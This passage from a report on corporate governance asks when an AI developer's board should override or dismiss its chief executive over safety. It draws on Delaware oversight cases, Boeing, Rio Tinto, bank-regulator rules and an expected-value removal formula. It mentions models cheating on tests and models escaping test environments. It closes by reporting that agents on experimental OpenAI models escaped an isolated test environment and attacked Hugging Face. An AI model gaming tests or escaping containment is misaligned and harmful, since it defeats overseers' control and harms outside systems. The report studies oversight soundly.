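The chief executive first decides whether to tell the directors what he knows about the company's options. The board then monitors him. If the monitoring succeeds, the board chooses the project and he loses control, which he values for its own sake. If it fails, he chooses the project with the board's advice. That advice is better if he has shared what he knows, but a well-informed board also monitors him more closely. Independent directors monitor more closely still, so if the board is sufficiently independent, he may do better by withholding what he knows. Shareholders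 can then be better off with a friendlier board, because he tells it more when it monitors him less.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose good advice is worth 3 points to the chief executive and keeping control is worth 10. With a friendly board, reporting a worrying test result raises his chance of losing control by 20 percentage points. His average loss is 2 points, which is less than the advice is worth, so he reports the result. With a tough board, the chance rises by 50 percentage points and the average loss is 5 points, so he keeps quiet. Adams and Ferreira were describing the loss of control over a project, and a chief executive who might also lose his job has even more reason to hide the result.

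However, a board can make hiding results riskier. Suppose that safety staff and outside testers also report to the directors, which gives the board a 30% chance of discovering a hidden result, and that the directors will dismiss the chief executive if they discover one. If dismissal also means a loss of 10 points, hiding the result loses him 3 points on average. Reporting it to the tough board loses him 5 points but brings advice worth 3, a net loss of 2, so he reports it. The model therefore supports patience with a chief executive who reports bad news and then argues about what it means, but not with one who hides it.

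A later model, *Biased Boards*, examines how the distance between the directors' aims and the chief executive's affects communication between them. If the directors simply do whatever seems best after hearing his report, he communicates well as long as his aims are close enough to theirs. When their aims are too far apart, they learn nothing from his reports. A board that commits in advance to how it will respond gets more information. An AI developer's board might promise, for example, to respond to a reported test failure with a delay and a second test, and never to dismiss the chief executive on that ground alone.

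That model is about investment decisions, and applying it to safety is a stretch. If it does apply, though, the case for tolerating disagreement has limits. When a board and its chief executive are very far apart on safety, the board may learn nothing useful from him no matter how gently it treats him, so it would lose less information by replacing him.

### Safety as a pretext

A director who wants the chief executive gone for another reason, such as wanting his job or having an interest in a rival, can always say that the problem is safety. Because evidence about AI models is hard to interpret, her colleagues may struggle to show that she doesn't believe what she says, and a court applying the business judgment rule would start by presuming that she does. OpenAI's reply to Musk accused him of using safety as a pretext in this way, though he was a competitor and no longer a director.

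But directors can also use pretexts to keep a chief executive. If they fear him or expect to profit from the release, they can call his recklessness an honest difference of opinion. A rule requiring proof of misconduct would also tempt directors with sincere safety worries to search his expenses for something that looked like cause. At Disney, the trial judge wrote, Eisner and Litvack were "unable to manufacture the desired result," but a more determined board might succeed.

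It helps to ask a director who wants the chief executive dismissed what would satisfy her. If she is afraid of one model, blocking its release should be enough. If the chief executive accepts the delay and she still wants him dismissed, she should give her colleagues another reason.

### The cost of turnover, and the comparison with strategy

Replacing a chief executive disrupts a company even when the severance is small. The board has to find a successor, other managers may leave, and decisions are delayed. At an AI developer, the researchers might follow the chief executive to a competitor that takes fewer precautions, in which case a removal meant to reduce danger could increase it.

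Boards regularly accept drawbacks like these to replace a chief executive whose strategy they no longer believe in, often without accusing him of anything, and few people think this improper. Anyone who thinks a board may dismiss a chief executive for expanding abroad too fast, but not for releasing models too fast, has to explain why a disagreement about safety should give him more protection.

One possible explanation is that strategic mistakes produce better evidence than safety mistakes. A bad expansion eventually shows up in the accounts, whereas a board that fears a catastrophe may be acting on a forecast that nobody can check. If it dismisses the chief executive and no catastrophe follows, the directors may never learn whether they prevented one or lost a good executive unnecessarily. However, a company can usually close a foreign office that loses money, while a safety error may be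 impossible to correct by the time the evidence is equally clear.

The fact that some errors are permanent is a better argument for overriding a chief executive than for dismissing one, since the board can lift an override a month later if its fear was mistaken. A dismissal is much harder to undo, and it doesn't stop a release by itself, because the successor may also want to go ahead.

The comparison with strategy is strongest when the dispute covers the company's whole approach to risk. If the directors expect to overrule the chief executive on one model after another, they disagree with him about how to run the company. Boards ordinarily treat that as reason enough to look for someone else, even if he is entirely honest and obeys every vote.

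### Who is responsible

Another argument for restraint is that a board that keeps intervening in safety decisions leaves the company with two bosses. After an accident, the chief executive can say that the directors made the decision for him, and the directors can say that they relied on what he told them.

Disney had a similar problem one level down, between its chief executive, Michael Eisner, and its president, Michael Ovitz. Ovitz had joined believing that he and Eisner would work together like a junior and a senior partner. Eisner had a very different idea, and two senior executives refused to report to Ovitz. When Ovitz failed, he blamed Eisner for micromanaging him, while the shareholders blamed Ovitz for ignoring Eisner's instructions. The trial judge did not have to decide which account was right, because the reason for the failure did not affect Ovitz's severance.

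When a board repeatedly overrides a chief executive, it becomes unclear who is responsible for the decisions, but removing him can end that confusion. A successor who shares the board's view of risk can make the decisions and answer for them. The existing chief executive may instead promise to carry out decisions he thinks are wrong, and the directors then have to judge how far to rely on that promise. Between board meetings he will decide how much time the testers get, which warnings reach the directors and how to read an ambiguous result, and the board will vote on very few of those choices.

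## When danger justifies or requires intervention

The arguments for patience with a chief executive mostly assume that the board will have time to correct a mistake. They are much weaker if the company could release a model and a criminal could use it to shut down a hospital before the directors next meet.

An outside director knows less than the chief executive but is under less competitive pressure. In a radio interview, WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), former OpenAI director Helen Toner described the leading AI companies as locked in a race. All of them say they want to build the technology the right way, she said, but when a competitor is close behind, it is hard to trust them to think about the risk as the public would. A director with no product to launch can more easily ask than the chief executive can whether the company would take the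 same risk without that competitor.

Within the company, only the directors can overrule the chief executive, so they are the people outsiders depend on for protection from a dangerous model. This gives the directors a moral reason to intervene, and Delaware law adds a narrower obligation called the duty of oversight.

### The duty of oversight

Lawyers also call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a health-care company. Prosecutors had charged Caremark over payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and the company paid about $250 million. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting such problems to them.

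In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach and treated a breach of this duty as disloyalty. A Delaware company's charter can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. Directors breach the duty if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore it. Even gross negligence does not breach it. The bank in *Stone* had paid $50 million in fines after its employees failed to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, a federal law against money laundering. Its directors still won because they had put considerable resources into compliance.

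Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, is the leading example of a board that apparently made no attempt to monitor safety. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) takes its facts from a stockholder's complaint, which judges generally have to accept as true when deciding whether to dismiss a case. Inspectors had been finding dripping condensation and other hygiene problems at Blue Bell's plants since 2009. The company had five positive tests in 2013 for listeria, a bacterium that can kill, and ten more in 2014. Managers knew this, but the minutes of the board's 2014 meetings do not mention it. In September 2014, the directors heard that an outside sanitation audit had gone well.

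Three people died in the listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell's ice cream. According to the shareholder complaint, the company's directors first discussed the contamination in late February 2015, two days after a limited recall began. A month later, after a further recall, they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive, Paul Kruse, and the rest of the company. Blue Bell recalled all its products in April.

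Blue Bell's board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors replied that the company followed food regulations and that managers kept them informed about operations. Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, found this inadequate because managers probably mention some operational issue at every board meeting of every company. He considered food safety "mission critical" because Blue Bell sold essentially one product.

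Strine also had to decide whether one director, W.J. Rankin, could be impartial about suing Kruse. Kruse's father had hired Rankin as his assistant in 1981 and later promoted him to finance chief, and the family had led a campaign to put Rankin's name on a college building. Rankin had once voted against Kruse on whether one person should be both chief executive and chairman, but Strine held that suing someone is a much more serious step than voting against him. Dismissing a chief executive is also a more serious step, so a director who sometimes votes against him may still be too close to him to dismiss him.

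The Boeing case involved both kinds of failure. Two crashes of its 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge on the Court of Chancery, let stockholders sue the directors. According to The D&O Diary (2021), a blog about directors' liability, she found they had adequately alleged that the board had no proper means of overseeing safety before the first crash and that it ignored warnings between the two crashes. The press had reported on the plane's faulty flight software within weeks of the first crash, but the directors put off their own investigation.

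*In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, a note by the law firm Potter Anderson, adds that Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the stockholders had not shown that the board was incapable of deciding for itself whether to sue the officers. *Boeing* (2021), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, places the ruling in a series of cases in which independent directors faced possible personal liability after product-safety disasters.

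In the Blue Bell ruling and the 2021 Boeing ruling, the judges decided only that the lawsuits could continue, not that directors had breached their duty. The Boeing suit ended in a $237.5 million settlement that also changed how the board oversees safety. Stockholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so the money goes to the company and not to the victims' families.

In January 2023 Laster, the judge who later decided the Market Basket case, held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Stockholders had accused David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's, of ignoring widespread sexual harassment and committing some himself. Most officers are responsible mainly for their own departments, but a chief executive is responsible for the whole company. If the chief executive of an AI developer learned that a model had escaped from its test environment and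 deliberately kept this from the directors, he might breach his own duty of oversight. The board would then have a much stronger complaint against him than a disagreement over safety.

### A duty to respond, not to dismiss

No judge said in these rulings that a board should have dismissed its chief executive. In March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors, who had known about the harassment and responded with measures such as new training and policies. He treated their earlier decision to discipline Fairhurst, rather than fire him, as a business judgment.

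Boeing's directors won a second case in August 2026. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers had removed four bolts during a repair, left no record of removing them, and never put them back. Zurn (2026) dismissed the stockholders' claims against the directors in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* because the board had clearly been paying attention. It had discussed airplane safety at every meeting in the relevant period, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years.

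The stockholders gave ninety-five pages of examples of warnings to the board about matters such as inexperienced workers, defective parts and debris left inside aircraft. Zurn held that these were at most yellow flags. A red flag must make the need to act so clear that a director who ignores it must be consciously disregarding her duty. It must also be closely related to what later goes wrong. According to one 2023 report, efforts to stop workers from wrongly certifying steps as complete had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn saw this as a problem managers were still working on and held that the board did not have to step in.

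Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026), a law firm's note, emphasises that the board had agreed to slow production to protect quality and safety. In most of Zurn's examples, though, management delayed the targets, and the directors did not need to show that they had overruled anyone.

A board can therefore meet this duty while the company remains unsafe. The directors of an AI developer might receive monthly reports that its models sometimes cheat on tests, along with managers' descriptions of what they are doing about it. Those directors are probably safe from liability even if the cheating continues, though they might still be making a serious mistake.

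Removing the chief executive could be the only adequate response if he is the source of the danger. In April 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 miners. Stockholders alleged that the company's chief executive dominated the board, knowingly flouted mine-safety laws and put miners at risk to cut costs. In 2011 the Court of Chancery found these claims plausible. Zurn noted that directors cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly causing it to break the law for profit.

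Directors who learn that their chief executive is breaking the law can't meet their duty by asking him for another report. They have to try to stop the lawbreaking, and if he would ignore a board decision overruling him, they probably have to suspend or dismiss him. Even then, the legal test is whether they made a real effort to stop it, not whether they dismissed him.

### Lawful but dangerous projects

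Most successful oversight claims involve lawbreaking. Delaware judges distinguish legal risk, the danger that a company will break the law, from business risk, which is inherent in its plans. The law gives directors a clear standard, but courts let them decide how much business risk to take. When Citigroup lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit that blamed the directors for failing to monitor the risk.

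A 2022 case about SolarWinds, a software company, is a closer analogy to AI. Hackers had hidden malicious code in its software to get into its customers' networks. The judge dismissed the suit against the directors and observed that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case in which a court might do so.

Suppose tests suggest that an AI developer's new model could help an amateur attack a power grid, and no law forbids its release. If the directors study the results and approve the release, they have almost certainly met the duty of oversight, however unwise the decision is. If they never asked for the results, stockholders have a better argument that they breached it, because safety is as central to a company that sells only AI models as it was to Blue Bell. But Blue Bell had to follow detailed food-safety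 laws, and Strine's opinion was largely about compliance with them. A judge might refuse to extend the opinion to a danger that no law covers.

New laws can turn a business risk into a legal one. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer's directors knowingly let the chief executive release a model in breach of its framework, they can't easily defend this as a judgment about business risk. Under older laws, a company that keeps running AI agents it knows are breaking into other companies' computers may be committing a crime.

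This gap in the duty of oversight limits only what directors must do. They may still stop a lawful project because they think it is dangerous, and the business judgment rule protects that decision as much as a decision to go ahead. A board that acts only when the law requires it to will usually not act until there is clear evidence of lawbreaking.

### What a mission adds

Directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh outsiders' interests. If they never asked what a model might do to outsiders, stockholders could argue that they ignored a legal obligation as well as a business risk. This would make the claim more like those that succeed, but the argument appears to be untested.

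A nonprofit's purpose can justify a removal that would be hard to defend commercially. Toner said the directors dismissed Altman to strengthen OpenAI and make it "more able to achieve its mission" (Fortune, 2023). Under that standard, directors may accept a large financial loss if the removal serves the mission, but they have to consider whether it will. If the removal would leave the nonprofit with no influence over how anyone develops AI, the mission could be a reason to keep the chief executive.

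OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. A director can cite that mission to argue for slowing down, or to argue that a careful company has to stay ahead of careless ones. The mission is more useful for ruling out some arguments. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the directors of its for-profit company would consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. A director there who opposes delaying a release over safety concerns therefore has to explain how the release serves the mission, and can't rely on the revenue it would bring.

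Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both voted to dismiss Altman, argued in the *Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies' self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure to make profits, and that governments needed to regulate them. In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, Toner said that OpenAI's board could not do its job without trust in the chief executive or the information it needed. She wanted AI companies to disclose how they make decisions and what risks they see, and to let independent auditors test their systems and check their claims.

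In November 2026, Toner told The Verge's podcast Decoder that she would "of course" vote again to remove the chief executive, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She also said that if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, we are in a bad position. That is a good argument for oversight, but it is also a reason not to expect too much from a removal, since it gives the same job to another person.

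### Boeing in 2019 and Rio Tinto in 2020

Dennis Muilenburg was chief executive and chairman of Boeing when two 737 MAX planes crashed. Regulators grounded the model in March 2019, after the second crash. In October the board replaced him as chairman with David Calhoun, another director, but kept him as chief executive so that he could concentrate on running the company. In early November Calhoun said on television that, from the board's point of view, Muilenburg had done everything right.

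The following month the head of the Federal Aviation Administration criticised Boeing's schedule for returning the plane to service as unrealistic, and Boeing announced it would suspend production. Muilenburg left on 23 December, nearly fourteen months after the first crash. Boeing said it needed new leadership to restore confidence and repair its relationships with regulators and customers.

On 24 May 2020, the Anglo-Australian mining company Rio Tinto blew up two irreplaceable rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia to reach more iron ore. People had used one of them as long as 46,000 years ago. The blast was lawful because the state government had consented to it in 2013. But by 2020, archaeologists had told the company how important the site was, and the site's traditional owners, the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people, had asked it to stop. The chief executive, Jean-Sébastien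 Jacques, told a parliamentary inquiry that he had learned of the shelters' importance only after the blast.

Rio Tinto's board asked one of its directors to lead a review. In August the board cut the bonuses of Jacques and two other executives but kept all three in their jobs. Large Australian investors and the traditional owners' supporters thought this was far too lenient. On 11 September the company announced that the three would leave by mutual agreement. Jacques would stay until the company found a successor, or March 2021 at the latest.

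Both boards therefore tried milder measures first and removed the chief executive only after important outsiders had lost confidence in the company. Both removals came too late to prevent the harm that led to them, and earlier removals might not have prevented it either. Boeing's directors had more than four months between the crashes, and they would have prevented the second if they had overridden Muilenburg and grounded the plane in that time. They could have done this without dismissing him, and dismissing him without grounding the plane might have achieved nothing.

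At Rio Tinto, if Jacques did not know how important the shelters were, the directors probably did not either, and they could hardly dismiss him over a blast they knew nothing about. They needed a rule that any plan to destroy an important site had to go to senior managers or the board first. An AI developer could have the same problem if the team that runs a dangerous experiment is several levels below the chief executive.

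Two cases also can't show how often early intervention works. Disasters lead to lawsuits and inquiries, whereas a board that removes a chief executive before anything goes wrong may never learn whether it prevented an accident. Cases like Boeing and Rio Tinto are therefore much easier to find than successful early removals, even if early removals often succeed.

### How much directors need to understand

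Outside directors usually know less about the technology than the people who build it, but they can still ask about safety problems. Blue Bell's directors needed someone to tell them that the factories kept testing positive for listeria, and they needed to ask what managers were doing about it, which they could do without being microbiologists. The directors of an AI developer can likewise ask which tests a model failed, who thinks the failures matter, and whether anyone has changed those tests since.

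Boards can also acquire technical knowledge. In its settlement with stockholders, Boeing promised to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. Under Boeing's reporting system, directors are supposed to learn of serious incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable, and its chief aerospace safety officer briefs the board twice a year. An AI developer could copy most of these measures.

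Even with expert directors, an AI company's board would lack anything like the decades of accident investigations and engineering standards that aviation relies on. Toner told WBOI that there is no settled science of how to develop AI safely and that the companies are improvising. An expert director might therefore be as unsure as everyone else about whether a model is safe. But the same uncertainty also weakens the chief executive's claim to deference.

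Expertise has limits in established fields too. Boeing's safety committee consisted of independent directors with extensive technical or safety experience, and Boeing still delivered a plane with four bolts missing. Directors can't inspect every plane or every model themselves, but they can insist that someone does, and find out what happens when that person objects to a delivery or a release.

The technical objection is a stronger argument against dismissing the chief executive than against a delay, because a delay gives directors who do not understand a test result time to get a second opinion.

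### A less careful successor or rival

A board might remove a chief executive for safety reasons and end up with someone worse. Calhoun, the director who had publicly defended Muilenburg, succeeded him in January 2020 and was still in charge when the door plug blew off four years later. Federal regulators then audited Boeing and its main fuselage supplier and alleged 97 instances of noncompliance. This suggests that a new chief executive alone will not fix a factory, so a board that wants safer products has to know what the successor will do differently. It does not prove that Calhoun was less careful than Muilenburg, because he also faced a pandemic and a severe shortage of experienced workers.

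The objection about rivals is harder to answer. If a cautious company delays a model and a careless competitor releases a similar one a month later, the public may be no safer, and the competitor may gain customers and influence. A chief executive may make this argument sincerely.

But every company in the race can make the same argument, and if every board accepts it, no company will slow down. A release can also make rivals less careful. Toner told SRF that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, many companies, including Google, skipped internal safety procedures to get a similar product out quickly. If she is right, directors can't treat their rivals' behaviour as fixed when they decide whether to hold a model back.

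The argument works better for some dangers than for others. A long delay by one company may achieve little if a rival soon offers criminals the same help with hacking. But a rival's recklessness is no reason for a company to risk its own model escaping from its test environment and attacking someone. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed its latest model and paused its training and testing after reports that AI agents were behaving unexpectedly. Toner, who thinks the companies are in a race, told WBOI that this was a good decision.

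Before dismissing a chief executive who wants to keep up with a rival, the directors should ask him what evidence would persuade him to stop. He might accept a delay if the model had a specific defect that the company could fix in six weeks. If he would go ahead whatever the tests showed, as long as a competitor was close behind, the competition does not make it any safer to leave him in charge.

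## Setting the threshold: fault, severity and likelihood

A board should usually keep a chief executive who honestly disagrees with it about a small danger, and remove one who hides evidence of a large danger. Most disputes fall between these two cases, so the directors have to judge how much the chief executive is at fault and how severe, likely and imminent the danger is.

### Combining fault and danger

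An honest disagreement involves no fault. A chief executive who defies a vote has rejected the board's authority, and one who conceals a test result has withheld facts the board needs to exercise that authority.

Dangers also differ in severity. A danger is ordinary if the company could repair the damage or pay for it, as when a model gives customers wrong figures. It is serious if people could die or a service such as a hospital network could fail, but the damage would be limited. It is catastrophic if a very large number of people could suffer irreversible harm, for example because a model escaped human control.

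The table below combines the two. This combination is original to this report, so no court, regulator or company has endorsed it. It assumes the danger is plausible and could arrive before the board next meets.

| | Ordinary danger | Serious danger | Catastrophic danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Let him decide, and review the results later | Override him and keep him | Override him at once; replace him if the board expects to overrule him repeatedly or can't rely on him to comply |
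| Defiance | Warn him in writing; remove him if he does it again | Suspend him and enforce the decision through others; remove him unless he has a very good explanation | Suspend him the same day, secure the models, then remove him |
| Concealment | Find out what else he has withheld; remove him if he did it knowingly and more than once | Suspend him while someone investigates; remove him if he did it knowingly | Suspend him on credible evidence; remove him if he did it knowingly, even once |

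The law would usually let a board go further than this, as it did at Market Basket. The table concerns what is justified.

Concealment gets a harsher response than defiance in some respects because the directors can't tell how far it extends. If they discover that a chief executive hid one failed test, they don't know how many others he hid, whereas they do know which votes he ignored. Concealment is harder to prove, though, because a chief executive who passes on a false result may have believed it.

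A distant danger calls for a milder response. If a catastrophe would require two more years of research, the directors can restrict that research and see how the chief executive behaves. If the catastrophe could happen this week, they may have to suspend him before they know whether he is at fault.

The hardest case is a chief executive who is honest and obedient but, in the directors' view, wrong about the risk of a catastrophe. Although he has done nothing to deserve dismissal, removing him could be justified to protect innocent people rather than to punish him. The board should still overrule him first, and the case for replacing him grows stronger if it has to do so repeatedly.

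### A rule for weighing the cost of removal

The table leaves open how likely a catastrophe must be before removal is worth the trouble. A simple expected-value rule can help with that. Remove the chief executive if:

p × H × r × s > D

In this rule, p is the chance that the harm will happen if the chief executive stays, H is the size of the harm, and r is the share of it that a successor would avert. The removal has a chance s of holding, meaning that employees, investors or a founder do not force the board to take him back. D is the cost of disruption, including severance, delays and the loss of people who leave with him. H and D have to be in the same unit, such as billions of dollars, so the directors must first put a monetary value on avoiding a death or a blackout.

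Suppose p is 5%, H is 100, r and s are both 0.5, and D is 2. The expected harm is 5% of 100, or 5. A successor would avert half of that, or 2.5, but the removal has only an even chance of holding, so its expected benefit is 1.25. That is less than the harm from disruption, which is 2, so the board should not remove him.

The directors can also calculate how high p would have to be to justify removal. Dividing D by H × r × s gives 2 ÷ 25, or 8%. If they could raise s to 0.9, perhaps by lining up a respected successor and talking to the main investors first, the threshold would fall to about 4.4%, and a 5% chance of harm would be enough to justify removal. Whether a board should remove a chief executive can therefore depend on how well it has prepared. Directors can easily overestimate s, as OpenAI's board found in 2023 when it took Altman back within days.

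So far the rule compares removal only with doing nothing. An override may avert less of the harm than a successor would, but it does much less damage. Suppose it would avert 40% of the harm, has a 90% chance of holding and does damage of 0.3. The next table compares the options, still assuming a 5% chance of a harm of 100.

| Option | r | s | Expected benefit | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
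| Removal with an even chance of holding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 | −0.75 |
| Removal that will probably hold | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.25 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Override that he obeys | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Override that he evades | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.3 | −0.075 |

If the chief executive obeys an override, it is by far the best choice. Removal would be better only if p were above about 19% and the removal would probably hold. If he evades the override, it averts only 5% of the harm and is not worth doing. Removal is then the best option once p exceeds 4.4%, provided it will probably hold.

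Defiance and concealment matter so much because they make milder remedies ineffective. A chief executive can evade an override by ignoring it or by hiding the decision that the directors would override. A board therefore has reason to consider the executive's fault even if it cares only about preventing harm and not about what the executive deserves.

Concealment also makes the estimate of p unreliable. Suppose the chief executive's reports imply a 1% chance of harm, but the directors catch him hiding a failed test. They learn little about the model from the test itself, but they trust his reports less. They now think it equally likely that the reports are otherwise accurate or that he is hiding problems that would put the chance of harm at 19%. Their new estimate is the average, 10%, which exceeds even the 8% threshold for a removal that has only a 50% chance of holding.

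If the chief executive evades the override and a removal probably would not hold, both options do poorly on these numbers. The board then needs to make one of them more likely to work. It could prepare the removal better, or choose an override that does not depend on his cooperation, such as giving the head of security sole control over the files needed to release a model.

### Where the formula fails

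Nobody knows p, including well-qualified directors. Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on how to keep AI systems under human control, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. He is about as well qualified to estimate p as any director is likely to be. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He called his forecast of when AI might fully automate AI research extremely uncertain, with a range from several months to several years. But a "meaningful risk" might be 2% or 20%, and with a threshold of 8% those figures lead to opposite decisions.

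A board also has to combine its members' estimates. Suppose five directors put the chance of harm at 1%, 2%, 4%, 10% and 30%. The average is 9.4%, above the 8% threshold, but the median is 4%, and three of the five would vote to keep the chief executive. Neither averaging nor voting is obviously correct. The average depends heavily on the director who estimated 30%, who may have misread the test results or may be the only one who understood them.

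The formula is still useful if the directors start from the threshold. "Is the chance of a disaster above 8%?" is easier to answer than "What is the chance?", and sometimes all the directors will give the same answer. When they don't, they can see what they disagree about. For example, two directors may agree about the model but not about whether the staff would accept a new chief executive.

A second problem is that H may have no obvious upper limit. If H is a million instead of 100, and all else is equal, the threshold for p falls from 8% to 0.0008%. Almost any frightening story would then justify removing almost any chief executive. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman told the council in September that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable. A board that took this literally could not keep him or appoint anyone else who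 intended to build advanced models.

An enormous H also magnifies the risks of removing him, because a successor might be slightly more likely to cause the same catastrophe, and a tiny increase multiplied by a million is also large. When the same catastrophe could happen whether he stays or goes, the size of H matters much less than whether removal makes the catastrophe more or less likely. The directors should therefore ask for a specific account of how the catastrophe could happen and what a different chief executive would do to prevent it. If nobody can give one, they have no good reason to think r is above zero, however large H is.

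The share r can also be negative. Suppose a successor has a 60% chance of being more careful and averting 80% of the harm, and a 40% chance of being more reckless and adding 30% to it. The average r is then 0.36. With s = 0.9 and p = 5%, the benefit is 1.62, which is less than the loss from the disruption. A board that has already chosen a successor can estimate r far better than one that plans to look for a successor after the removal.

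A failed removal can make the danger worse. In the formula, it incurs D and leaves the danger unchanged, but a chief executive who returns after the board tried to dismiss him may face fewer directors willing to oppose him. If a failed attempt would add a fifth to the expected harm, the benefit in the original example falls from 1.25 to 0.75.

Finally, r depends on how soon the harm could occur. A successor who needs a month to take charge will prevent almost none of the harm expected next week. When the danger is urgent, the directors should first have whoever controls the machines stop the release or experiment, and deal with the chief executive afterwards.

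### Why boards may wait too long

Directors can also get D wrong by counting their own discomfort as a cost to the company. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, Taylor (2010) tried to measure how much they do this. In his model, a board cannot observe a chief executive's ability, but learns about it each year from the company's profits and everything else it knows, such as how he spends his time. It then decides whether to keep him or replace him with someone whose ability is also uncertain.

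Dismissal has two costs in this model. Shareholders bear the first, which includes severance, search fees and lost profits. Only the directors bear the second, which Taylor calls entrenchment and which may include months of stress and the loss of a friend.

Taylor had to build his own data on dismissals. According to The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011), he took the companies in Forbes magazine's yearly list of executive pay and read the Wall Street Journal's reports of why each chief executive who left between 1970 and 2006 had gone. He counted a departure as a firing if the board said it was one, if reporters described it as forced, or if death, illness or a new job did not explain it. On this measure, companies fired about 2% of chief executives a year.

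He then asked what cost of firing would make the boards in his model dismiss chief executives as rarely as real boards did. In an interview, he put it at about $1.3 billion, of which only $300 million was a real cost to the company. The remaining $1 billion was entrenchment. The model predicts that without entrenchment, firings would rise from 2% to 13% a year and shareholder value by 3%.

The dollar figures need caution. In his summary of the paper, Taylor says only that boards behave as if replacing a chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million, much less than the figure in the interview. He infers entrenchment from the gap between the model's predictions and what boards do, but other factors the model leaves out could also contribute to that gap. He found almost no entrenchment in the larger half of the S&P 500, possibly because directors there care more about their public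 reputations. The directors of a famous AI developer may be more like them than like the average board.

Entrenchment can also be useful. Taylor points out that shareholders may accept a friendly board because it helps them attract a talented chief executive, but his model can't show whether this trade-off benefits them.

Taylor's estimates suggest how much a reluctant board could raise its own threshold. If directors inflated the cost of removal in the same proportion as in the interview, from 0.3 to 1.3, they would treat the D of 2 in the worked example as nearly 9. They would then wait until the chance of harm was about 19%, instead of 4.4%, before attempting a removal that would probably hold. Taylor studied returns to shareholders, so this only illustrates how the same habit could affect a decision about safety.

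A reckless chief executive may go years without a disaster, so directors judging him on safety have to rely on other signs, such as whether he reports bad test results before anyone asks.

### How regulators remove bank officers

Section 1818(e) of title 12 of the United States Code sets the test American bank regulators must meet to remove a bank's officers. *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions* (2022), a manual from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), divides the test into misconduct, effect and culpability. The agency must show that each of the three is more likely than not.

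Misconduct means that the officer broke a law, a final order or a written agreement with the regulator, engaged in an unsafe or unsound practice, or breached his duty to the bank. The effect can be a loss to the bank, harm to its depositors or a gain for the officer. The regulator can also rely on damage that the bank will probably suffer or harm that could reach depositors.

Culpability requires either personal dishonesty or "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety or soundness. The manual counts concealment as dishonesty. Disregard is willful if an officer deliberately does something he knows carries abnormal risks, and continuing if he keeps doing something whose abnormal risks are obvious.

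An officer's sincere belief that he is being careful may therefore not protect him. A banker who keeps making wildly unsafe loans despite repeated warnings from auditors could meet the test without lying. The chief executive of an AI developer might act similarly, which supports replacing some chief executives who only disagree with the board. But bankers have long experience of which loans fail, while AI developers still argue about which risks are obvious.

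A cease-and-desist order, which tells a bank or an officer to stop an unsafe practice, has a lower threshold than removal. The regulator does not have to prove culpability, and it can begin the process when it has reasonable cause to believe that the practice is about to start. The order works much like a board's override of a chief executive. If the officer violates it once it is final, the statute counts that violation as misconduct in a later removal case.

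The regulator can also suspend an officer before it has proved its case. It must have given him written notice that it intends to remove him, and must decide that suspension is necessary to protect the bank or its depositors. The suspension takes effect when he receives the order and, unless a court intervenes, lasts until the regulator drops the charges or makes a final decision. The hearing normally takes place thirty to sixty days after the notice. The manual reserves suspension for extreme cases, such as an immediate threat to the bank.

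A company's board should not copy the whole test. A banker whom a regulator removes generally can't work at any other insured bank without written permission, and it is reasonable to demand strong proof before ending someone's career. A board takes away only one job, so while a case that would satisfy a bank regulator gives it very strong grounds for removal, a weaker case may also give it good grounds. The industry-wide ban also makes removal more effective in banking. An AI developer's former chief executive could start a rival company the following month and take the same risks there, which would reduce r.

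### OpenAI's agent incidents

OpenAI's troubles in 2026 are hard to place in the table because the public knows a fair amount about the danger but very little about Altman's part in it.

In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later.

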